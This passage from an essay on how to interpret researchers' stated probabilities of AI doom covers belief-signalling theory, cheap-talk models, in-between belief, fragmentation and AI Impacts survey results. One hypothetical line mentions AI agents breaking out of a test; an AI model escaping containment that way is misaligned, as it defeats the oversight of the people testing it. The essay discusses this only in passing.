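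A defender of the publicity theory can narrow it to the companies that were building the most capable models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A warning about such models advertised their products more than Apple's, and strict rules would have troubled them less than they would have troubled a firm trying to catch up. That would explain why their leaders gave warnings and Apple's did not. It explains Huang and Nadella less well, because their companies also stood to gain from the publicity. Every laboratory that trains a frightening model needs chips, and Nadella's company had invested billions in OpenAI.

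At least some of the leaders who warn also differ from the rest because they worried about AI before they had any to sell. We would expect the pattern Lovely found if they were sincere, but we would expect roughly the same pattern if the narrower publicity theory were true. The pattern is strong evidence against the idea that the technology industry as a whole profits from the fear and spreads it.

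### Opinions that show where a person belongs

People can also send signals without planning to. The philosopher Eric Funkhouser argues that some beliefs are signals, as are the remarks that express them. In *Thoughts for Sale* (2022), an essay on a Cardiff University blog, he compares the human mind to the bakeries where his father worked, where some employees made the bread and others sold it. Accurate beliefs help a person get what she wants from the world, he thinks, while other beliefs help to "sell" her to people who might hire, trust or befriend her. A belief can help to sell her without being accurate, just as a peacock's tail attracts mates even though it makes it harder for him to survive.

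Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, calls something a signal if some process has successfully designed or selected it to communicate information, so that a receiver will detect it and behave differently. That process may be biological evolution, the spread of a culture, or one person's gradual discovery of what wins approval. Nobody has to intend to communicate. A poison dart frog's bright skin is a signal to predators, although the frog did not choose it.

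A belief can meet this definition only if other people can detect it. Funkhouser traces how that became possible. Many animals respond only to physical features, such as a colour or a song. More sophisticated animals can recognise that another creature is pursuing a goal, and a gorilla can use its gaze to show an experimenter that it wants a latch opened. Humans also attribute beliefs to one another, including false ones. Psychologists test young children for this ability with a story in which Sally leaves a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A child who understands false beliefs will expect Sally to look in the basket when she comes back.

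Once people have this ability, they can treat someone differently because of what she believes, before she acts on it. They usually learn what she believes by listening to her, and they may then infer more about her from what they know about the kind of people who tend to believe it. In Funkhouser's example, an American denies that humans are changing the climate, and a listener infers that he is a Republican without learning anything about the climate.

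The holder of a belief gains from the listener's reaction. People may trust her more, expect her to keep her commitments, or find it easier to work with her because they know what she will do. A job candidate who believes in her own ability may impress an employer who has never seen her work. If others keep rewarding a belief, people will tend to acquire and keep it, whether or not it is true. In *A tribal mind* (2020), Funkhouser applies this to groups, whose members are biased towards beliefs that the group welcomes.

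Suppose a young researcher joins a circle of people who worry about AI. When she puts the probability of doom at 3%, they argue with her kindly for an hour. Some months later she says 15%, and they ask about her work and invite her to a conference. By then she has heard many arguments and has looked harder for mistakes in the reassuring ones. She sincerely believes the probability is 15%, and would say so to a stranger or write it in her diary.

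P(doom) is a good candidate for this kind of influence. Funkhouser expects signalling only from beliefs that people discuss and display to one another, which excludes most perceptions and mundane facts such as the best way home from work. People who worry about AI do compare their numbers. Funkhouser also points out that a socially useful belief can harm its holder, as when someone who wins friends by doubting Covid then refuses the vaccine. For now, a mistaken P(doom) does its holder little harm, and a researcher who says 15% when she should say 3% may never find out.

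Funkhouser calls this a belief, even though approval helped to produce it, because he thinks believing something means seriously accepting it as true in general, not just in limited contexts. People can come to believe something in a bad way and still vote and make moral judgments based on it. They can't believe something only because it benefits them, since they also need at least a weak connection to the evidence. So they rationalise, which both protects the belief and makes it easier to display. He suspects that they deceive themselves a good deal in the process and seldom know their own motives. He accepts that some people are hypocrites who fake their beliefs, but his theory doesn't depend on them.

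If Funkhouser is right, an expert's number can be a signal even if she sincerely believes it. The invented researcher's 15% is both her credence and a mark of membership. But Funkhouser explains only how a belief could come to work this way. He describes his method as "analytical rather than experimental" and offers no evidence about AI researchers. Approval can also push numbers down as well as up. Someone at a company where fear of extinction looks silly may sincerely arrive at 0.1% in much the same way.

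### Signals to oneself, and two concepts of belief

The philosopher Neil Levy (2018), in *Showing our seams*, found Funkhouser's original case persuasive but thought it left out some signals. A belief can be a signal to the person who holds it. A researcher who gave up a better-paid career to work on AI safety might cling to a high estimate because it reassures her that the sacrifice was worthwhile, even if her colleagues never hear the number. Funkhouser's 2021 paper allows for such beliefs, which he thinks can bring self-esteem or motivation. If people do signal to themselves in this way, promising respondents anonymity won't remove every signal, because the researcher will still know what she answered.

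Levy also argued that states short of full belief can be signals, and that these are more plausibly a distinct psychological kind than the beliefs Funkhouser describes. Someone in such a state might say 15% at every meeting and feel that she meant it, even though the figure had little influence on the rest of her thinking. Her colleagues would learn something about her loyalties from the number, but they would be wrong to use it to predict her other decisions.

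Evan Westra's *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* focuses more on what people are doing when they say that somebody believes something. It compares Sally, who is wrong about where her marble is, with George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory who told a television interviewer in 2021 that Donald Trump was still president and was running the government. If Sally went straight to the box that held the marble, an onlooker would conclude that she knew where it was, but if George admitted that Trump was out of office, his fellow believers would probably accuse him of disloyalty.

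Westra concludes that people use an epistemic concept of belief to track what someone takes to be true and predict what she will do, and a symbolic concept to track her social identity. Symbolic beliefs often predict action poorly. In 2016, millions of people believed that Democrats were abusing children in the basement of a Washington pizza restaurant. One man went there with a rifle to rescue the children, while the others mostly shared the story and left the restaurant bad reviews.

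A belief can also be strong in more than one way, and Westra distinguishes epistemic confidence from identity centrality. He is highly confident that Toronto is in Canada, but the belief isn't important to who he is. Many religious people organise their lives around a faith that they often doubt. A stated probability, taken at face value, measures only confidence. A researcher who puts doom at 10% thinks it probably won't happen, yet her conviction that AI is dangerous may matter more to her than almost anything else she believes. An audience that takes 10% for lukewarm concern and 50% for devotion is confusing confidence with centrality.

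One way to apply Westra's distinction is to watch how a group reacts when a member lowers her number from 20% to 2%. Her friends are treating the number as an estimate if they ask which argument persuaded her, and as a symbol if they wonder whether she is still on their side.

English speakers tend to say "think" about ordinary facts and "believe" about religion, morality and politics, according to the research Westra reviews. Hubinger's post fits this pattern, since he uses "believe" for the shared conviction and "think" for his own percentage. The conviction may therefore be symbolic and the percentage an attempt to be accurate. But one post is very little evidence, and many people use the two verbs interchangeably.

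There is better evidence that ordinary people notice the difference. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports three studies with 1,843 American adults. Earlier experiments compared beliefs about different subjects, such as the size of germs and the number of gods, so the subject might have explained the results. These studies kept the subject the same. In the paper's example, Jane and Jack both believe that a Republican will win the next election. Jane has studied American politics and uses her belief to predict the markets, whereas Jack's belief is part of his political identity and shows his friends where he stands.

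Participants attributed these kinds of belief in different circumstances, and expected different values and behaviour from the people who held them, even when they were equally certain. Vesga and colleagues predicted that people would be more likely to express a truth-seeking belief like Jane's as a percentage, and to describe it with "think". They also predicted that people would see Jane as deciding whether a Republican will win, and Jack as deciding to believe that one will. The distinction appeared on all three measures.

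The result about percentages is a problem for the signal view. Someone who wants to show loyalty does better to sound certain, and "I believe there is a 94% chance" sounds less than certain. If people associate percentages with attempts at accuracy, giving a P(doom) seems an odd way to signal loyalty. It makes more sense in a community that admires careful forecasting, where giving any percentage may show that the speaker belongs. However, Vesga and colleagues studied how people interpret other people's beliefs, so their results are only indirect evidence about the believers' own thinking.

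### How much an interested speaker can convey

Someone whose friends have shaped her credence doesn't know that her number is biased. The problem for a speaker who exaggerates on purpose is instead that her audience may expect it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what such a speaker can still communicate.

In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. She sends him a message, at no direct loss to herself, and he takes an action that affects them both. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a looming military conflict, where the sender knows how serious the risk is and the receiver decides how much to spend on it. For AI, the sender could be a scientist at a laboratory and the receiver a government deciding how strictly to regulate.

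The true danger, t, lies on a scale from 0 to 1. The scale measures danger in general, so 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of extinction. The receiver considers every value of t equally likely before he hears from the sender. He wants the strictness of his rules, a, to match the danger, so his loss is (a − t)². He does best by setting a to the value of t he expects after hearing her message. The sender wants rules 0.1 stricter than the danger warrants, so her loss is (a − t − 0.1)². Only she knows t, but both of them know everything else.

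Suppose he took her figures literally. If t was 0.5, she would say 0.6 and get the rules she wanted. Knowing this, he would subtract 0.1 from whatever she said, so she would say 0.7 instead, and he would have to subtract more. She therefore can't convey t exactly. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side has a reason to change, the sender in effect reports only which of a few ranges t lies in.

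Try two ranges that meet at a cut-off c. If she says "below c", the receiver expects t to be in the middle of the lower range and sets a = c/2. If she says "above c", he sets a = (1 + c)/2. A sender who finds t exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the messages, because otherwise senders just to one side of it would want to send the wrong one. The action she would like is c + 0.1, so this must lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

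c + 0.1 = ½ × (c/2 + (1 + c)/2) = (1 + 2c)/4.

Multiplying by 4 gives 4c + 0.4 = 1 + 2c, so c = 0.3.

The messages are therefore "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and they lead to actions of 0.15 and 0.65. If t is 0.2, the sender wants an action of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so she truthfully says "below 0.3". She would like to exaggerate slightly, but the only exaggeration he will believe is "above 0.3", and that would lead to much stricter rules than she wants.

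She can't convey more by adding a third message. In *Lecture 4*, Alexander Wolitzky (2024) derives a rule for the cut-offs, which implies that each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the sender's bias. Here that difference is 0.4. Three ranges would have widths of w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2 and cannot fit on a scale of length 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more she can convey nothing, and even a bias of 0.01 limits her to seven messages.

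The receiver can learn only a rough range from this sender's precise figure. If she announces that the danger is 0.62, he should understand "above 0.3" and set his rules at 0.65, exactly as he would if she had said 0.9. Knowing the range still reduces his average loss to about 0.031, from about 0.083 if he had no message and chose 0.5, and the sender does better too. There is always another equilibrium in which her messages are uninformative and he ignores them, but Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative one.

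Speakers may also want to play a danger down, as Coxon says insiders do when they talk to the press. If the sender wants rules 0.1 looser than the danger warrants, the cut-off moves to 0.7 and the actions become 0.35 and 0.85. The receiver in the model knows which way the sender leans, but the public doesn't know whether an Anthropic researcher, shortly before a share sale, would prefer more alarm or less. It therefore can't tell which correction to make. In another respect the model is too pessimistic, because nobody in it minds lying. If Hubinger would feel uncomfortable posting a number he didn't believe, the public can learn more from his ">10%" than the model allows.

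Speakers with a stake in their listeners' decisions can be more useful when they make comparisons. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products and a buyer who will take one at most. The seller doesn't care which one he buys, so she has no reason to mislead him about which is better. He buys half the time if she says nothing helpful, and two-thirds of the time if she tells him which is better. Similarly, a scientist who wants the public to be more alarmed might still be reliable on whether engineered viruses or loss of control is the greater danger, provided that either fear would suit her equally well.

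### How signals would show in the answers

Someone who is simply reporting her credence should give everyone the same answer to the same question until she learns something new, while someone who chooses the number for its effect should give different answers to different audiences. On the advertising theory, an executive would sound more worried in front of customers than in an anonymous survey. If Coxon is right about insiders, the executive would sound more worried in the survey.

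If people state a probability partly to show which group they belong to, the probabilities should differ between groups by more than the evidence can explain. Similar numbers within a group don't show this on their own, because friends read the same arguments and people who already worry about AI seek each other out. A better test would compare people who saw the same evidence and started with similar opinions, but then spent a few years in different social groups.

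We can also tell the theories apart by how people respond when incentives change. Suppose a company switches from lobbying for strict rules to lobbying against them, although no new evidence about the danger has appeared. Executives who had been sending a deliberate message would change it within weeks. People whose beliefs had been shaped by their colleagues' approval would probably change their minds slowly, as their colleagues came to approve of different views, and would feel that the arguments had persuaded them.

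| If the number is | In public and in private | In different groups with the same evidence | When rewards change but evidence doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a report of a credence formed on the evidence | Same answer | Similar answers | No change |
| A deliberate message to outsiders | Different answers | Different answers if the groups want different things from outsiders | Quick change |
| A sincere belief that marks membership | Much the same answer | Different answers | Slow change |

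A survey that finds the same answers in public and in private would therefore be good evidence against deliberate exaggeration. But it would hardly count against Funkhouser's theory, because the hypothetical researcher also writes 15% in her diary.

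## The view that respondents hold no single settled belief

Someone who writes a probability in a private diary is presumably sincere, but that probability may be a poor guide to how she thinks and acts the rest of the time. Suppose an AI researcher called Helen puts the probability that AI will kill everyone within ten years at 10%. She has thought about the question and gives the same answer to friends, strangers and pollsters, but she feels no fear.

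Philosophers have written a good deal about people whose reactions don't match their words in this way, mostly using examples unrelated to AI. They disagree about whether such people believe what they say, believe it only some of the time, or hold two contradictory beliefs.

### Between believing and not believing

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and often, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student says something clever than when other students do, and she needs more evidence to think a black job applicant capable than she does for other applicants. She may know this about herself and try hard to change it.

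Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Juliet believes in racial equality or that she doesn't. He takes believing something to mean having a cluster of dispositions, or tendencies to act, reason and feel in certain ways. In an example he borrows from Gilbert Ryle, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and draw conclusions from it, but will also skate warily, shudder and imagine disasters. People can have some of these tendencies without the others. Juliet is therefore in a state of in-between belief, and the most accurate way to describe her is to say where she behaves like an egalitarian and where she doesn't.

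Being an in-between case is different from being unsure. A skater who thinks there is a 50% chance that the ice is thin may act and feel just as one would expect at 50%, and would then be unsure without being an in-between case. Juliet is an in-between case even though she feels no doubt when she argues for equality. Whether Helen is one depends on whether she has the other tendencies that go with a credence of 10%, not on how far her figure is from certainty.

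Helen may lack some of these reactions for reasons that don't show she lacks the belief. Ryle's skater can believe that the ice is thin and still not warn the others, because he can't see them or would enjoy watching them fall through. Helen may be calm because the danger is years away and she can't picture it. Schwitzgebel also accepts that a man who stands trembling on a glass floor, high above the ground, believes that it will hold him, since only a few of his reactions don't fit that belief. Juliet's mismatch is much wider, because it extends to her judgments about particular people.

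By that standard, a lack of fear is not enough to cast doubt on Helen's 10%. Nor is talking about house prices in ten years, because her own estimate implies that humanity will probably survive. It would matter more if her particular judgments didn't fit her general one. Suppose a friend asks her about each of the next ten years separately, and each time she puts the chance that AI kills everyone that year at one in a thousand. Those answers add up to about 1%. She would then be rather like Juliet, who believes in equality in general but is slow to see ability in a particular black student.

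Helen's habits may also take time to adjust to a new belief. When Schwitzgebel hears that John has replaced Georgia as head of his department, he knows at once whose office to visit. But he thinks people's more important convictions, such as that their students deserve respect, change their conduct slowly and with effort. If Helen settled on 10% last month, her calm may show only that she hasn't got used to the idea.

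In a later paper, *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) argues that how to use the word "belief" in such cases is partly up to us. His example is Daniel, who says with passion that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professors, but is condescending to them when they meet. Some philosophers would say that Daniel believes whatever he sincerely endorses. Schwitzgebel prefers to reserve full belief for people who live accordingly, because he thinks we should care most about how people live. Using the word this way doesn't change any of the facts about Daniel. Similarly, two people could agree about everything Helen says, feels and does, and still disagree about whether she believes her 10%.

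### Stored beliefs

Other philosophers think there is a deeper fact about what a person believes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, hold that a belief is a representation stored in the mind, in the same sense that a computer stores data. A person may store a belief but fail to access it when she needs it. They think Juliet has separately stored two contradictory beliefs, an egalitarian one that she draws on when she speaks or plans consciously, and a racist one that guides low-level behaviour, such as crossing the street to avoid someone.

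Schwitzgebel had said that calling this believing both only causes confusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that the phrase describes something true about how her mind is organised, and that researchers can test claims about storage. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but has to infer that there are fewer than 127, should usually confirm the first more quickly. By the same reasoning, Helen should give a stored figure faster than one she has to work out. But a quick answer would show only that she had stored something, which might be the sentence "my P(doom) is 10%", memorised through repetition.

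Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also think that people store beliefs, but they give different explanations for different in-between cases. Someone who can recall an old friend's name only with a prompt has the belief but has trouble reaching it. Antonio, who feels sure of a higher power during a sermon but not in a debate, has contradictory beliefs. Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work has closed, but the next morning he drives towards it as usual. His conscious belief conflicts with a habit, or with some other state he isn't conscious of; he hasn't decided to gamble on a 10% chance that the bridge is open. Moore and Botterill think something similar is true of Juliet.

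Helen stays calm even while she states her estimate, so her calm can't just come from failing to recall it. Like Antonio, she might also believe that life will go on much as before, and rely on that belief whenever nobody is asking about AI. Or she might be more like Ben, with a sincere conscious belief that has no effect on whatever produces her fear. If a film about an AI disaster frightened her without telling her anything new, that would suggest her fear responds more readily to images than to percentages.

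### Credences that shift

It is also possible that people like Helen change their minds and then change them back. Darrell Rowbottom defends this explanation in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* with another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Kaipeng, who sincerely accepts the Stoic argument that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Perhaps Kaipeng accepts the argument in the barracks but stops accepting it under fire.

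Rowbottom describes two ways in which this could happen. One is a change in the person's information. He himself is confident that nobody is standing outside his office until he hears a knock. Write D(p | b) for a person's degree of belief in p when her background information is b. Kaipeng's might be

D(death is bad | death is not imminent) = 0.1

D(death is bad | death is imminent) = 0.9.

On the battlefield he learns that death is imminent, so his degree of belief that death is bad rises from 0.1 to 0.9, and he trembles. He isn't being ideally rational, since the nearness of death is hardly evidence that death is bad, but people are not always rational.

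The other explanation is that a change in mood alters the degree of belief directly, while the information stays the same. The noise, smoke and stench might frighten Kaipeng, and the fear might make him more inclined to think that death is bad. Rowbottom finds this explanation most natural for Antonio, whose faith seems to grow when he feels wonder and shrink when he is irritated.

Helen might say 4% in the morning and 10% in the afternoon, after reading that some AI agents had broken out of a test. That would be a response to information, and perhaps a reasonable one. Or she might say 10% on an anxious evening and 4% after a good holiday, having learned nothing in between. All these answers would be sincere. Rowbottom suggests that when we ask what somebody with changeable moods believes, we usually mean what they believe when calm. People are more likely to report that calm belief in a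 questionnaire they fill in at their desks than in a post they write during a public argument.

Shifting credences don't explain as well why Helen is calm at the very moment she says 10%. Schwitzgebel makes the same objection about Juliet, who might undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Rowbottom replies that credences may change too quickly for anyone to notice, and that people can be wrong about their own. Ramsey thought that we often judge how strongly we believe something by considering how we would act. But people often imagine that they would step in to stop a violent crime, and research on bystanders suggests that they rarely do. Helen may likewise picture herself taking a 10% risk seriously and report 10%, when her credence was 1% all along.

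The suggestion about very fast changes is weak because nothing Helen did could count against it. Rowbottom relies little on it, claiming only that shifting is a serious possibility in such cases, and he expects some of them to need other explanations. Changes over days or weeks are much easier to study, since a researcher can ask the same people again.

### Different information for different purposes

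A person can also have several bodies of information at once and use different ones on different occasions. Philosophers call such a mind fragmented. David Lewis gave the classic example, from his own life, in *Logic For Equivocators*. As Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum retell it, he believed both that Nassau Street and a certain railway ran at right angles to each other and that they were parallel. Someone can hold such conflicting beliefs for a long time if he never needs to think about them together.

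Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose describing a fragmented person with a table that lists what information is available to her in each kind of situation. In their example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone mentions her name, he can say at once where she lives. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say simply that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, or that he doesn't, we will wrongly predict one of these responses.

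Each row of the table can also contain a set of credences. Elga and Rayo then expect a rational person to do whatever has the highest expected utility according to the credences for her situation. Helen's table might look like this, though the figures are invented.

| Situation | Her credence that AI kills everyone within ten years |
|---|---|
| A survey asks for her P(doom) | 10% |
| She reviews a safety plan at work | 10% |
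| She decides how much to pay into her pension | 0.5% |

On this account, Helen would not be lying to the survey or pretending at the pension office, and neither her mood nor her knowledge of AI would have to change between the two. In this respect the account differs from Rowbottom's. The table is about choices, so it could explain why Helen saves as if the risk were tiny. But fear isn't a choice, and to explain her calm we would also need an account of how fear gets its information, such as the separate stores that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe.

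If the table had a new row for everything Helen did, it would fit any behaviour and so wouldn't explain her behaviour. Elga and Rayo therefore want the fewest rows that still account for most of a person's rational behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this kind of fragmentation theory only restates the facts unless it specifies what is stored where. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave that to psychologists, just as ordinary decision theorists assign people credences without describing their brains. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than some rival theories but still calls the idea of separate fragments "a crude simplification".

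Fragmentation doesn't permanently excuse Helen from comparing the rows. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but they have to search for the answer. When they find it, old information becomes available for a new purpose. Something similar could happen if Helen, while filling in her pension form, suddenly remembered that she had told a survey 10%. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* says that rationality requires people to engage often in trains of thought that make their states of mind more unified. Once Helen has noticed the two figures, she has much less excuse for keeping both.

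### Working assumptions and automatic reactions

Some people who give a number may not be reporting a belief, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it, which means using it as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. An engineer designing a footbridge may assume that a crowd will fill it, although she doubts this will ever happen. She sensibly uses that assumption to choose the thickness of the steel, but not to estimate how long she will take to walk across.

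Helen may have adopted 10% as a working assumption because her team needed a figure for its plans. That would explain her calm, since she would have no more reason to fear the assumption than the engineer has to fear the crowd. She could also switch to 20% tomorrow to test the plans, though she couldn't decide to believe 20%. Giving the figure is honest as long as her audience knows it is an assumption, but a survey of people's opinions will record it as her opinion unless she explains. Hubinger's ">10%" doesn't look like a working assumption, because he introduced it with "I personally think".

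A working assumption may become a belief after a person defends it in public. In an experiment that Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith published in 1959, people did a boring task, turning knobs, and then agreed to tell others it was fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum recount that those who were paid $1 for this later said they liked the task more than those who were paid $20 did. The usual explanation is that $1 was too little to justify lying, so they came to think they hadn't lied. The comparison is loose because Helen isn't lying when she uses her team's figure, but after defending 10% on several panels for no fee, she might well come to believe it.

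Helen's lack of fear is also compatible with belief on Cohen's account. Schwitzgebel quotes Cohen's definition of belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act on it. Helen can feel that "there is a 10% chance" is true without feeling frightened. Cohen would say she believed it even if she ignored it in everything she did, as long as she felt it was true.

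Tamar Gendler would also say that Helen believes her 10%, and would attribute her calm to an "alief", Gendler's term for a habit or automatic reaction. The man on the glass floor believes that he is safe but trembles because of an alief. Helen would have the reverse, a belief that there is danger and an alief that everything is fine. Gendler distinguishes the two because beliefs respond to evidence, whereas aliefs change only as habits do.

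Schwitzgebel thinks this draws the line too sharply. If he starts parking in a different place, he soon walks there without thinking, so habits respond to evidence too. He also suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give up their opinions about racial equality if the evidence turned against them. The same could be true of P(doom). Helen may have kept her 10% through several years of good and bad news, and her considered opinion would then be no more responsive to evidence than her calm. "Alief" is still a useful word when fear is the only thing missing, but it would poorly describe someone who also reasoned, planned and judged particular risks as if the danger were close to zero.

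### Which attitudes are incompatible

Critics often accuse people like Helen of inconsistency. Two attitudes are incompatible if they can't both be right or rational together, and many that look odd side by side are compatible by this definition.

One pair that fails it is a 5% probability of extinction from any AI cause and a 10% probability of extinction because humans lose control of AI. Median answers in surveys of AI researchers have shown this pattern. If the period is the same, every future in which loss of control kills everyone is also a future in which AI kills everyone. Write A for extinction from any AI cause and C for extinction through loss of control. Since C cannot happen without A,

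P(A) = P(C) + P(A without C) ≥ P(C).

Helen's figures are inconsistent, because A follows from C and so must be at least as probable, yet she gives A 5% and C 10%. Suppose, ignoring the difficulty of collecting, that she sold a £1 bet on A for 5p and bought a £1 bet on C for 10p, both fair prices by her figures. She would lose money whatever happened. If C happened, the £1 she received would cover the £1 she owed, leaving her 5p down. She would also lose 5p if neither happened, and £1.05 if A happened without C. Rowbottom mentions the same sort of mistake, being surer of one thing than of another that follows from it, as a mark of irrational shifting.

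The laws of probability require Helen to change at least one of her answers, but they don't determine which. She could raise the 5%, lower the 10% or do some of both. Her mistake doesn't show that she was insincere, because each question may have brought different dangers to mind.

It is also common to hear someone put extinction at 10% and say that AI is good on balance. If "good on balance" means that AI will probably turn out well, there is no conflict, since 90% of the probability remains. It may instead mean that AI's expected value is positive. Let G be how much better than a world without advanced AI things will be if humanity survives, and L how much worse extinction would be. The expected value is

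0.9 × G − 0.1 × L,

which is positive whenever G is more than a ninth of L. A person who counts extinction as five times as bad as the good outcome is good gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and one who counts it as twenty times as bad gets 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. Both can hold the 10%, but only the first can consistently add that AI has positive expected value. Many people would find her values appalling, because she accepts a one in ten chance of everyone's death for the sake of the benefits, but her opinions are compatible.

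Helen's normal pension contributions alone don't show that she disbelieves her own figure of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. By that figure, she still has about a 90% chance of needing the money, so the risk alone may justify only a small change in her saving. How small depends on how she values spending now against spending later, and on what she thinks AI will do to her income if she survives.

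Whether a credence of 10% is compatible with feeling no fear depends on what belief is. If credence is how a person would act, as Ramsey thought, feelings are not part of it. If belief includes feelings, such as the shudder of Ryle's skater, Helen falls slightly short of full belief. She isn't irrational on either view, because fear might do her no good. Comparing this risk with others she fears is more informative. If she lies awake before an operation that has a one in a thousand chance of killing her, the size of the risk can't explain why 10% leaves her calm. The operation is next week, it threatens her in particular, and she can picture it. Those differences may explain her calm, but they also mean that her fear doesn't measure her credence.

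The last pair comes from a forecaster who published two figures for doom in 2026, an "inside view" of 42.22% and an "all-things-considered" 17.42%. The forecaster reached the inside view by estimating each step in an argument for doom and multiplying. The other figure also takes account of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, whose median estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. The forecaster gave them a weight of 60%:

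0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. The first is the probability that the forecaster's own argument supports, ignoring other people's opinions, and only the second is meant as a credence. Similarly, a doctor may think her own examination points to one disease but, after hearing from three colleagues, expect the patient to have another. The forecaster would be inconsistent only if they used both figures as credences, for instance by buying bets on doom at 42p and selling them at 17p.

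Figures can be compatible and still unsettled. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is not the same event as extinction, and the forecaster admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. A year earlier, the same person's inside view was 37.5% and their overall figure was 3.38%. The inside view then rose by less than five points, while the overall figure became five times as large, at 17.42%, mostly because the forecaster changed how they combined the inside view with other considerations. The forecaster seems to have had a fairly stable argument but no settled view about how far to trust it, which makes it hard to describe either overall figure as a settled credence.

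### How to interpret a divided answer

When someone's attitudes conflict, Schwitzgebel chooses which one to call their belief according to what we want to know. If we want to predict which side Juliet will take in a debate, it is right to say that she believes in racial equality, but if one black student is advising another on whether to take her class, it is fairer to say that she doesn't. This is a better reason for choosing than those given in arguments about hypocrisy, where accusers usually assume that conduct shows the real attitude and defenders usually appeal to what the person says after honest reflection.

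The same is true of Helen if her reactions and particular judgments match her figure as poorly as Juliet's match hers.

| To predict | Look first at |
|---|---|
| What she will say on a panel | The figure she gives when asked |
| What she will recommend to a government after a week's thought | The same figure, and her reasons for it |
| Whether she will stop a worrying test late on a Friday | What she has done on other Fridays |
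| Whether she will go on saving | What she saves now |

Her pension would probably be a poor guide to her advice to the government, and her P(doom) a poor guide to how she spends her Friday afternoons. If she has separate bodies of information, both predict what she does, and neither is her one real belief. If her credence shifts, she really held each figure while it lasted. In one version of their theory, Elga and Rayo don't claim that a person "really" has a particular table, and ask only which table is most useful.

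If he had to choose, Schwitzgebel would say that Juliet has the racist belief, because it fits more of her daily life and her reflective moments are rare. That reason is weaker for Helen. Juliet's quick impressions of students do harm, but Helen may have most of her influence through reports, testimony and votes, which she has time to think about. Her considered estimate of 10% may matter more there than her calm, which nearly everyone else shares. Quick reactions matter a great deal for a manager who has to decide in a hurry whether to release a model, and his stated probability is weaker evidence of what he will do.

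Answers that break the laws of probability need different treatment. If Helen says 5% for all AI causes and 10% for loss of control, which is one of those causes, a reader shouldn't average them to 7.5%. The two answers are about different events, and the average would estimate neither. It is better to show her both answers and ask her to reconcile them. If she immediately raises the 5% and says she had forgotten about loss of control, the 10% probably reflects more of what she knows. If she can't decide, a reader can fairly report only that she thinks the risk is around 5% or 10%. That is vaguer than either answer, but it still separates her from people who would say one in a million.

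## Whether the answers survive a change in the question

Helen's inconsistent figures, 5% for extinction from any AI cause and 10% for extinction through loss of control, match the median answers to two questions in a 2022 survey of AI researchers. The difference between the medians may be due to how people respond to wording, but because each researcher received only one of the questions, we can't conclude that any particular researcher was as confused as Helen.

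### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys of people who publish at major AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from 2016, in which 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted (21%) replied. The team asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also asked how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be, and respondents gave a probability to each of five answers. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

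In 2022, 738 researchers replied, about 17% of those contacted. Of these, 149 gave the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another group of 162 gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI has the same result, and their median answer was 10%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the next survey, from October 2023. It drew 2,778 participants from six publication venues instead of two. It repeated both extinction questions with larger groups and added a third, which covered only the next hundred years.

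The latest survey dates from December 2024. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after excluding people it had invited by mistake, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. On the general extinction question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%.

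| Date of survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines beat humans at every task | Even chance that machines can do every job | Median for extinction or severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | About 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

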